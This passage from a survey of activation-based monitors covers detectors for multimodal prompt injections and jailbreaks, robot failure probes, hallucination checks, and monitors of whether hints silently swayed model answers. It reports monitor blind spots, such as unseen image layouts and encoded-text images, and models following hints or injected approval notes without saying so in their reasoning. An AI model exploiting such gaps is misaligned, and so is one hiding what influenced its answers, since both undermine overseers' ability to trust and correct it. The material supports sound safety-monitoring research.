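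An average detection rate can hide complete failure on one kind of attack. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99 per cent of the image injections in one collection but missed all 140 in another, whose visual layout did not appear in the training data. On Phi-3.5, it caught all 140. When Azov and colleagues averaged Gemma-3's hidden states over all positions instead of using only the last one, detection in the second collection rose from zero to 76 per cent, so the information was present at positions the detector had not used. Averaging was useless for text, where it caused false alarms on more than 80 per cent of harmless inputs.

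### Speech and video

Most of the evidence on audio comes from Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, who looked for layers in which the same content has similar hidden states in different forms. For audio, they took $N$ spoken sentences and their transcripts. With $e_i$ as the averaged hidden state of a transcript and $a_i$ as that of its recording, their score for a layer is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(e_i, a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i, a_j).$$

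The score is the similarity of matching pairs minus the similarity of mismatched pairs. In LLaMA-Omni 8B, a speech model with 32 layers, it peaked at layer 21. At that layer, the team trained a small neural network to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, using text prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser. They built separate classifiers for images and for text in many languages, each on a different model.

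The audio classifier averaged 93 per cent accuracy across nine test sets, but most of these sets contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent on them. The lowest accuracy, 82 per cent, was on Jigsaw, which mixes toxic and harmless comments. The same synthesiser also produced the speech for most of the tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the classifier can recognise harmful words in clear synthetic speech, but it provides little evidence of how well the classifier handles background noise, strong accents, tone of voice or dangerous sounds without words.

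Verma and colleagues point out that a classifier reading a model's hidden states can't find harm in an input the model doesn't understand. Their image classifier caught 95 per cent of harmful pairs of images and questions, but only 0.4 per cent of one set in which the images contained encoded text. A separate guard model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, flagged 99 per cent of the same set, but without harmless encoded images for comparison, we can't tell whether it recognised the content or just the encoding. Their text classifier was close to guessing on requests written as program code, then became nearly perfect after seeing fewer than five examples. Hidden-state detectors can therefore adapt quickly once someone has noticed a new type of attack.

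None of these four teams tested video. *V-DEAL* found that hidden states reflect harmful footage, which suggests that a video detector could work. But a video's harm may depend on the order of events, and a single state at the end of the prompt might not preserve that order.

### How do separate guard models compare?

A guard model reads the same content as the main model and separately judges whether it is safe. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents guard models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before classifying text, images, video or audio. It is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' detector of the same name. According to the paper, the larger model consistently outperformed earlier guard models and general models with safety training. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers the same four kinds of input. Its 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 86.4 per cent on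 prompts and 72.9 per cent on replies.

The first of these figures can't be compared with SALLIE's overall F1 of 0.87 on Phi-3.5, because the test sets differ. The commercial judges in Azov and colleagues' test give a more direct comparison. They were much better than the hidden-state detectors on text, with almost no false alarms. On images, GPT-4.1-Mini missed a third of the jailbreaks and almost a quarter of the injections, while SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed none. However, SALLIE used 65,000 labelled examples, while the judges had only a written instruction. Both judges are also small models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A fair test would be to train a guard model and a hidden-state detector on the same examples and compare them at the same false positive rate.

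Hidden-state detectors have a clear speed advantage over guard models, because the main model computes the states anyway. Verma and colleagues' classifier checked a set of harmful prompts in 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest guard model they tested and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. Some other hidden-state detectors are slower. SALLIE's search through stored image examples took about a second on Gemma-3, but compressing the states to 64 numbers cut this to less than 0.05 seconds with almost the same accuracy. On LLaVA, Gan and colleagues' detector took about 1 second per prompt, while a full reply without a detector took 12 seconds. The detector saves time only when it stops a reply, because the model still has to write the whole answer to harmless prompts.

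Guard models are easier to move from one system to another than hidden-state detectors, which need new stored examples or new training for each model, and often new thresholds. Guard models don't need access to the main model's hidden states, so they also work with models available only through a company's API. They can check the main model's outputs as well as its inputs. A developer can also combine the two by running the hidden-state detector, which uses less compute, on every prompt and the guard model only on the suspicious ones. Some companies already do this with probes on text models. The hidden-state detector must then miss few unsafe prompts, because the ones it misses never reach the guard model.

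## Can internal signals warn of robot failures and visual errors?

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. For example, a robot may drop a cup, or a caption may mention a dog that isn't in the photograph. These errors happen partway through a longer process, so a monitor has to check the hidden states repeatedly as the model runs. In simulation, such monitors catch most robot failures, though often late. They are less reliable on physical robots, and they raise many more false alarms when the task or scene changes. Hidden states also give useful warning of invented objects in captions, but asking the model whether the object is there works about as well.

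### Reading a robot's progress

The robots in these experiments run on vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs the next few movements. The most common one here is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone is PaliGemma, an ordinary vision-language model, so a probe can read its hidden states in the usual way.

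Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remains. They used only successful demonstrations, averaged the hidden states over all tokens at one layer, and labelled each step $t$ of a demonstration of length $T$ with the share of time left:

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}.$$

During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the value expected in a successful run of average length $\bar T$:

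$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\right).$$

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the expected value at step 40 is 0.60. A reading of 0.75 gives a score of 0.15, so the robot seems to be about 15 steps behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Held-out demonstrations are enough to set the threshold, so the monitor needs no examples of failure.

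*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) took a more direct approach. The researchers let VLAs attempt many tasks, labelled each run as a success or a failure, and trained a small network to predict the label from the final layer's hidden states. This training requires many failed runs, but nobody has to mark when each one went wrong. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other, SAFE-LSTM, carries a memory of earlier steps.

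### Setting a threshold over time

Suppose the robot drops a block at step 30 and the progress reading then stays at 0.70. The expected value keeps falling, so the score rises by 0.01 per step. Suppose also that the highest scores in ten successful runs were 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.25.

| Threshold | Delay between drop and alarm | False alarms in ten successful runs |
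|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 4 |
| 0.2 | 20 steps | 1 |
| 0.3 | 30 steps | 0 |

The last column depends on each run's highest score because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. A monitor that made 100 independent checks per run, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, would raise at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of successful runs.

Conformal prediction turns this kind of count into a guarantee. Take the highest scores from 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of them. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. Gu and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the run:

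$$\delta_t = m_t + h_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the average score of successful runs at step $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough to keep the chosen share of successful runs below the line from start to finish. SAFE-MLP needs a moving threshold because its summed score rises in every run, including successful ones.

A monitor can also wait for the score to stay high. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) require three consecutive frames above the threshold, which filters out brief spikes but adds a short delay.

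### Results in simulation

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their probe on 300 successful runs of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 new runs, half of them failures. They trained SAFE on the same 300 successes plus 300 failures. They also tested Robometer, a separate vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The last three columns of the table use thresholds that allow false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. Alarm time is the average share of a failed run that had passed when the alarm came.

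| Monitor | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | not tested | 34% | 72% | 0.56 |

The probe nearly matches SAFE without training on any failures, and it takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with about half a second for Robometer. But it misses more than a third of failures at this false alarm rate. It is also worse than SAFE-MLP at separating individual moments before and after a failure, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.894. π0.5 had trained on all of the "new" tasks, so they were new only to the monitors.

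Alarm time doesn't measure how much warning an operator gets. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the moment of each failure by hand but don't report how long before or after it the alarms came. A progress monitor will usually react after the task has stalled, but SAFE can sometimes warn earlier. For one VLA in simulation, SAFE-MLP flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step, when nothing had yet gone wrong. It was probably detecting how hard the task or starting position was. Difficulty may also explain the signal that predicts disagreement between audio and image answers.

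### Could a clock do as well?

Many simulators end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures continue until a time limit, so a long run is nearly always a failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied 262 simulated failures, all of which ended at the 220-step limit. A score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC of a simple monitor that measured how long the arm had been nearly still fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they compared only the early part of each run.

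Gu and colleagues dealt with this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest run if successful runs ended early. SAFE-MLP then averaged 0.78 on new tasks across four simulated set-ups.

The progress monitor's score includes a term for elapsed time, $t/\bar T$, which grows regardless of the probe's output. A run that lasts one and a half times the average length therefore scores 0.5 even if the probe's output correctly indicates that the task is finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues report neither a baseline that uses only elapsed time nor a correction for run length, so some of the 0.909 may be due to elapsed time.

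The probe's performance does depend on which model's hidden states it uses, though. With the same formula, the AUROC was 0.93 for a probe trained on hidden states from π0.5, 0.88 with PaliGemma, and 0.61 with Robometer before fine-tuning. PaliGemma was not trained on robot actions, so much of the signal is probably information about how the scene looks rather than about the robot's planned actions.

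That would leave a blind spot. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an earlier version of the probe that gave almost the same readings when the instruction named a different object. A robot that smoothly puts the wrong fruit on the plate could therefore appear to be on schedule. π0.5 does make this mistake. It still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials when the team changed the fruit in the instruction. A probe trained on altered instructions, at a later layer, did respond to the change, but it explained only 33 per cent of the variation in progress on normal runs, compared with 95 per cent for the earlier probe.

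### Results on physical robots

In the physical test, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a Franka arm on six tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving an open bag of candy without spilling it. They recorded 20 runs per task, half of them failures. The AUROC for separating moments before and after failure ranged from 0.92 for the candy bag to 0.26, far worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. Spilled beans take up a small part of the image and don't necessarily slow the robot down.

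The paper reports an average of 0.78 for the probe, the best of all the monitors, but the plain mean of the probe's six scores is 0.72. FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual the hidden states look, has a plain mean of 0.76. The published averages may pool the moments from all tasks. The scores are also unstable because there are only ten failures per task. For example, the probe did much better on coffee beans when that task was left out of its training (0.84). On new tasks its mean was 0.81, clearly ahead of FAIL-Detect's 0.69. The paper reports no false alarm rate or alarm time for the physical robot.

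Gu and colleagues tested SAFE-MLP on 13 physical tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. All runs of a task had the same length, so run length could not be used to predict failure. The AUROC was 0.87 on tasks from the training set but only 0.64 on new ones, well below the simulated results.

Ahmed and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on one physical task and 0.60 on another, and neither result was clearly better than chance. Their operator stopped failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong, so the runs contained little failing behavior to detect. The best variant detected 8 of 11 failures on a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. Half of its alarms came at least two seconds before the operator stepped in.

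### False alarms in new conditions

The conformal guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on new tasks in five settings, and in three of them it raised more false alarms than intended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built their own version of SAFE and aimed for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the rate on held-out simulated tasks was 26.5 per cent.

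*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a physical arm after changing the lighting, clutter, objects or wording of the instruction. SAFE's F1 score was 0.41 with one VLA and 0.75 with another, while flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised SAFE's scores to 0.54 and 0.81, so only the second was better than flagging every run. These figures are averages over target false alarm rates from 10 to 90 per cent, many of which would be useless in practice.

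Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a robot that stops, resets and tries again. In simplified form, the highest false alarm rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures caught, $S$ the cost saved by stopping a failed run early and $C$ the cost of interrupting a good one. They counted a reset as 1 and a typical successful run as 0.1. In one simulated set-up, 13.7 per cent of runs failed and the monitor for a nearly still arm caught 87.9 per cent of them, on average 87 steps before the time limit. That saved 0.09 per failure, while each false alarm cost 1.24:

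$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\times\frac{0.879\times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 0.01.$$

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, so using it was worse than letting every run finish. In the two main set-ups, even a detector that stopped every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below 2 to 3.3 per cent. Failures in these simulations waste time but break nothing. If stopping early also prevented damage, $S$ would be larger and a higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable.

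### Changing the robot's signals

In the August experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to steer π0.5 along the probe's direction. They changed the first layer's hidden state so that the probe would read the task as 20 per cent further along. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions didn't come closer to those of the later stage. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one layer and one strength. Sadeghi and Becker found that probe weights tend to make poor steering vectors, so a different direction representing progress might still work.

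Ahmed and colleagues had more success with single features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of several VLAs, then named each feature after a fact that held almost every time the feature was active, such as "the gripper closes next". A monitor that used only the named features caught 99 per cent of π0.5's simulated failures, typically 10 steps after they began, and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs.

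They then held single features at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, another VLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent for 12 of 14 directions of movement, while random directions in the model's activations had little effect. In π0.5, raising a feature had the opposite effect. Raising the one for movement along the positive x-axis cut the share of such steps from 36 to 6 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for random features. A feature can therefore be used for both detection and control, but its name is not a reliable guide to which way it will push the robot. The team ran these tests only in simulation and did not try to use the features to prevent failures.

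### Objects that aren't in the picture

Vision-language models often describe objects that are not in an image. Unlike a question about an invented country, the image contains the evidence needed to avoid the mistake.

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict visual errors before the model writes its first word. They ran eight models on 10,000 questions about images, about a third of them concerning objects, and had a language model judge which answers contained hallucinations. They then used small neural networks to predict these labels from the models' hidden states. With the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93 for seven models and 0.61 for the eighth. With the image encoder's output alone, it was 0.61 to 0.79.

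The questions came from six benchmarks and were split into training and test data by question, not by benchmark. A probe could therefore do well by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, as Akarlar's probe for false answers mostly did. These figures don't show how well the probes would work on a new kind of question. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest using the warning to make a model abstain or to pass the question to another system.

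In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) check each object as a model writes a caption, and act on the result. When the model first names an object, they ask it separately whether that object is in the image and measure the probability of "yes". They combine this with a linear probe on the hidden state at the object's name. The probe learns without human labels from four rough signs that an object is invented, such as how little the hidden state changes when a grey image replaces the real one.

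The two models Wang and Lai studied most closely use very different probability scales. Rejecting 35 per cent of objects would require a threshold for "yes" of 0.75 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 in Qwen3-VL. Wang and Lai therefore rank each new object by risk against a record of earlier ones and reject a fixed share with the highest risk, updating the threshold every ten images. This keeps the rejection rate within 3.3 percentage points of its target but doesn't control false alarms. With a target of one fifth, the system would eventually reject about a fifth of the objects even in a long series of images that the model described perfectly.

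When the system rejects an object, it deletes the word for that object, bans the word and lets the model continue. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs.

| Check | Share rejected (target) | Real objects named | Invented objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,232 | 431 |
| Probe only | 20% | 1,151 | 223 |
| Asking only | 20% | 1,176 | 210 |
| Both | 20% | 1,198 | 183 |
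| Both | 40% | 970 | 35 |

Asking the model works slightly better than using the probe, and combining the two works better than either alone. At the lower setting, the combination removes more than half of the invented objects and few real ones. The higher setting also removes a fifth of the real objects. On a second set of images, AMBER, the share of Qwen3-VL's captions with an invented object fell from 60.1 to 8.3 per cent, but the captions also mentioned 22 per cent fewer real objects. The system had started from 100 unlabelled AMBER images, so the result shows that it can adapt to new data with a small unlabelled sample, but not that it would work without adapting.

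Wang and Lai's correction changes the text, not the hidden states, so it can't show whether the signal their probe detects causes the error. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a direct intervention on five models. Suppressing the components that contribute to hallucination reduced invented objects by up to 76 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Scaling each component separately worked better than pushing along a fixed direction. The same components were also involved in errors about how objects relate to each other, but not in errors about their attributes, such as colour.

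## Do activations tell a monitor more than text and outputs do?

When Wang and Lai checked captions for invented objects, asking the model whether an object was in the picture worked slightly better than probing its hidden states. It is also unclear whether many other monitors benefit from reading hidden states. Hidden states are computed from the prompt, so a probe may score well by using information that is also available from the prompt, the reply or the output probabilities.

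### How far the text alone goes

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states reveals it but prompting the model does not. They tested methods that use a second language model to describe activations in words. On simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the better method averaged 64 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B and 61 per cent with Ministral 8B. The same two models scored 64 and 68 per cent when they received only the text.

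Ordinary probes can have the same problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's written analysis of some code included steps such as tracing data flow. The probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers given only the words of the same passages did about as well.

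In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes on hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Across full test sets, probes on the model's own states had no reliable advantage over probes on a different model's states for the same question. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems, so a probe on one model can predict the other's success by detecting that a question is easy.

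The comparison is more informative on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On those questions, probes on the model's own states had a small advantage in two sets of factual questions, with an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher across four models, but no consistent advantage in mathematics. This is probably because the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be judged from the problem itself, while whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training.

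### Reading a finished conversation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs the exact computation that produced an answer. The paper uses forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. A model read each post and answered A (the author is in the wrong) or B (the author isn't), without writing any reasoning. It also answered with a hint added to the post, such as "I think the author is in the wrong".

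Let $q_c$ be the answer without the hint, $q$ the answer with it, and $q^*$ the answer that the hint suggests. The monitor has to predict

$$y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q_c \neq q^* \text{ and } q = q^*,\\ 0 & \text{if } q_c = q^* \text{ and } q = q^*.\end{cases}$$

When the model gives the hinted answer, the monitor has to tell whether the hint changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway. In Qwen3-14B, the hint had changed about 29 per cent of these answers.

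The monitor is the same model with a small trained addition. As a transformer processes a conversation, each attention layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up information. Oldfield and colleagues left these stored vectors unchanged and added a question at the end of the conversation: "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" A special token at the start of this question switches on an adapter, which adjusts some of the model's matrices:

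$$u_t = W x_t + m_t\,BA\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to a matrix $W$ at token $t$, $u_t$ is the output, and $B$ and $A$ are a column and a row of trained numbers. The switch $m_t$ is 0 during the original conversation and 1 from the special token onward. The adapter can't alter the conversation, but it can learn which information to retrieve from the stored vectors of every layer, so nobody has to choose a layer. The monitor's score is calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

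To check that such a monitor can detect information that isn't in the text, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to one hidden state or subtracted it. The monitor learned to distinguish addition from subtraction.

### Three controls and a simple baseline

Oldfield and colleagues then trained separate monitors on altered copies of each conversation. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run.

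- **Paraphrase:** GPT-5.4-nano reworded the post but kept its meaning.
- **Reformatting:** The wording stayed the same, but the post and the model's answer appeared as quoted text inside a single user message.
- **Added system prompt:** The conversation stayed the same, but an opening instruction told the model that it was a replay of an earlier one.

They also tested a baseline that needs no hidden states, the logit margin:

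$$\text{margin} = \log p(q_{\text{alt}}) - \log p(q^*),$$

where $q_{\text{alt}}$ is the answer that the hint argues against. If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.55, the margin is −0.2, and the hint may well have tipped the balance. At 0.99 the margin is −4.6, and the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
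|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reformatting | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original computation scores highest in every model, but its lead over the strongest control is only 0.004 to 0.014. In Gemma-4-12B, the confidence interval for this lead includes zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from five reshuffles of the same data. Still, a small gain can matter when scores are already close to the maximum. In Qwen3-32B, a gain of 0.014 means the monitor ranks about 30 per cent fewer pairs in the wrong order.

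These results show that a monitor can do nearly as well without the original run, but they don't show that text is enough. All three controls still read the hidden states of the same model, which probably computes much the same things when it rereads the same words. A direct test of the text alone would use a trained classifier with no access to the model, and the experiment doesn't include one.

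In a second task, an agent reviewed proposed code changes, and an injected note said that a human had already approved the code. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.94 with the original computation, 0.93 with an added system prompt and 0.56 with the logit margin. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the original computation 0.80, a difference too small to be conclusive. The margin may therefore fail on a new task even if it worked on another.

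### When a paraphrase changes the behaviour

For 13 to 17 per cent of the test posts, the hint changed the model's answer with one wording but not the other. The model followed the hint in both versions, so its answer without the hint must have depended on the wording. This explains some of the paraphrase control's poor results, since that monitor sometimes read a run in which the model had behaved differently.

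These cases matter most because the general content of the post isn't enough to predict their labels. A monitor could do well on average by learning which kinds of story leave the model undecided, but that knowledge can't give the right prediction for both versions of a story if they have the same meaning and different labels. The average also mostly reflects easier cases, in which several kinds of evidence lead to the same prediction.

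Every monitor did worse on the posts where the paraphrase changed the label. The monitor with the original computation still had the highest average AUROC in all four models, often by a wider margin than on the full test set. The logit margin fell by as much as 0.275 compared with the other posts. Some of that fall is expected, because the selection picks out posts on which the model was nearly undecided, so their margins may differ little. Each test set had only about 130 to 170 such posts, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

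In a further test on Qwen3-14B, the monitor read the conversation without the hint and predicted whether adding it would change the model's answer. The original computation improved these predictions too, so part of the signal is probably the model's general tendency to change its answer. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know what the signal is.

### Putting activations into words

The monitors above learned from thousands of labelled examples of one behaviour. An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for might prefer a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict the effect of editing a prompt.

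In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict from the original conversation whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested.

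The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they rarely said that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had worked on models trained to hide a secret or a quirk, where the hidden concept was easy to spot because it appeared in the tool's output but nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often already in the prompt, so it stands out less in the output.

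Activations can contain information that text descriptions of them fail to convey. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a linear probe could find information about a hint in a model's activations, but text from three description tools improved a monitor's results by no more than 5 per cent.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that reasoning for problems. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared this kind of monitor with probes on three text models. The study gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints and kept only the replies whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. GPT-5-nano read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, then judged whether the hint had changed the answer.

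Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as this reader, and probes applied at the end did better. In a harder version of the early test, which also included cases where the model resisted the hint, the probes had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

This is useful evidence about silent behaviour, but the comparison favours the probes. They had thousands of labelled examples, while the reader was a small model with written instructions. The probes may also use a shortcut. When a hint is right, a model that usually answers correctly will mostly reach the hinted answer on its own, so a probe could often predict the label from whether the hint is correct. A stronger reader could work out whether the hint is correct from the question.

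A reader can have all the relevant information and still misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of it, and the reference answer. The jury put 42 per cent of one model's analyses in the right category, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. It also unanimously accepted a claim that certain characters in a string would cause a memory overflow, even though the functions involved all stop at the same character.

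### Did the answer come from the image?

For vision-language models, the reader may have to judge whether an answer relied on the picture. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) added a misleading text hint, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, to geometry problems whose images contained the whole question. It tested only problems that the model usually solved without the hint, so if the model chose the hinted answer more often with the hint, the text must have drawn it away from the picture.

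Qwen3-VL-32B read the reasoning in two roles. The hint reader was told what the hint was and judged whether it had influenced the answer. The image reader was not told about the hint and judged whether the answer was based on the image. The score is based on the share of influenced answers that the reader flagged multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it did not flag. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.25.

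| Model that wrote the reasoning | Hint reader | Image reader |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, short reasoning | Often misses the influence, because the text doesn't mention the hint | Does better, by noticing conflicts between the reasoning and the answer |
| Reasoning-trained, long reasoning | Does better, because the text often mentions the hint | Often mistakes the answer for one based on the picture |

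In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found no such option and chose the hinted answer, 90°. The hint reader classified the model as having ignored the hint, but the image reader flagged that the answer didn't follow from the calculation. In another, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived option D from the diagram, then wrote that the professor had said C and answered C. The hint reader caught this, but the image reader labelled the answer visually grounded because most of the reasoning was about the diagram.

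In the second failure, the monitor had the information it needed, since the model openly stated in its reasoning why it chose C. A more careful reader should catch this. But GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as Qwen3-VL-32B when Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tried it as an image reader with one kind of hint, and InternVL3-38B did worse. The hint reader's results are also optimistic for real use, where nobody tells the monitor which misleading cue to look for.

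A model's reasoning can also be consistent and still contradict the picture. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted one false statement at the start of a model's reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a cap. On photographs they had described correctly without the false statement, ten models recovered the right answer 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with 86 per cent when a written description replaced the photograph. The models that accepted a false claim almost never questioned it in writing, so a monitor that reads only the text would have little evidence of the error. These models still attended to the object, which suggests that their hidden states might reveal the conflict, but attention alone doesn't show that a probe could detect it.

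### When is access worth having?

A probe that performs no better than a text monitor can still be worth using, because it takes less compute than running a separate model to read the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes also flag problems before the model uses any compute on reasoning.

Access to hidden states is more valuable when a model gives no explanation for its actions. In the code-review task, Qwen3-14B wrote only a one-letter verdict, and its output probabilities revealed little about the injected note. The monitor doesn't have to run while the model is acting. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the hidden states afterward by running the recorded tokens through the model again, and this worked almost as well as using the live states. An investigator with the exact transcript and the model's weights therefore doesn't need stored activations.

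The case for monitoring activations is weaker where the text already contains the evidence, as with the difficulty of a mathematics problem. To test whether a probe adds anything, a developer can train a text classifier on the same labels, compute the logit margin where the answer is a single token, and compare all three on the cases that the classifier and the margin get wrong. For images and audio, a model that receives the original picture or sound should replace the text classifier, since a transcript may leave out what the hidden states reveal.

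## How do activation monitors perform in deployed systems?

A probe often finds little that a good text classifier would miss, but it costs so much less that a company can afford to run it on every request. Google and Anthropic have both described probes built for their own products. In both designs, the probe is a first filter and a larger model checks the cases the probe flags, mainly because the probe alone would raise too many false alarms.

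### Why probes cost so little

Because a probe reuses hidden states that the monitored model has already computed, it adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a probe that reads $L$ layers with $d$ numbers each, that is about $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's system, give an example with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers:

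$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000.$$

A guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe that reads multiple layers. A probe that reads only one layer needs even fewer.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares how well probes and language models detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The first examples could be identified from a few telltale words, so the team had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write varied messages for each one. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier classified too easily.

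The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. On six outside datasets, including medical notes and mental health posts, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation. Larger prompted models did better.

With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. These figures may be optimistic, because GPT-4o labelled the test data and the researchers discarded the cases it rated ambiguous. Single words could also mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

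### What a 1 per cent false positive rate means

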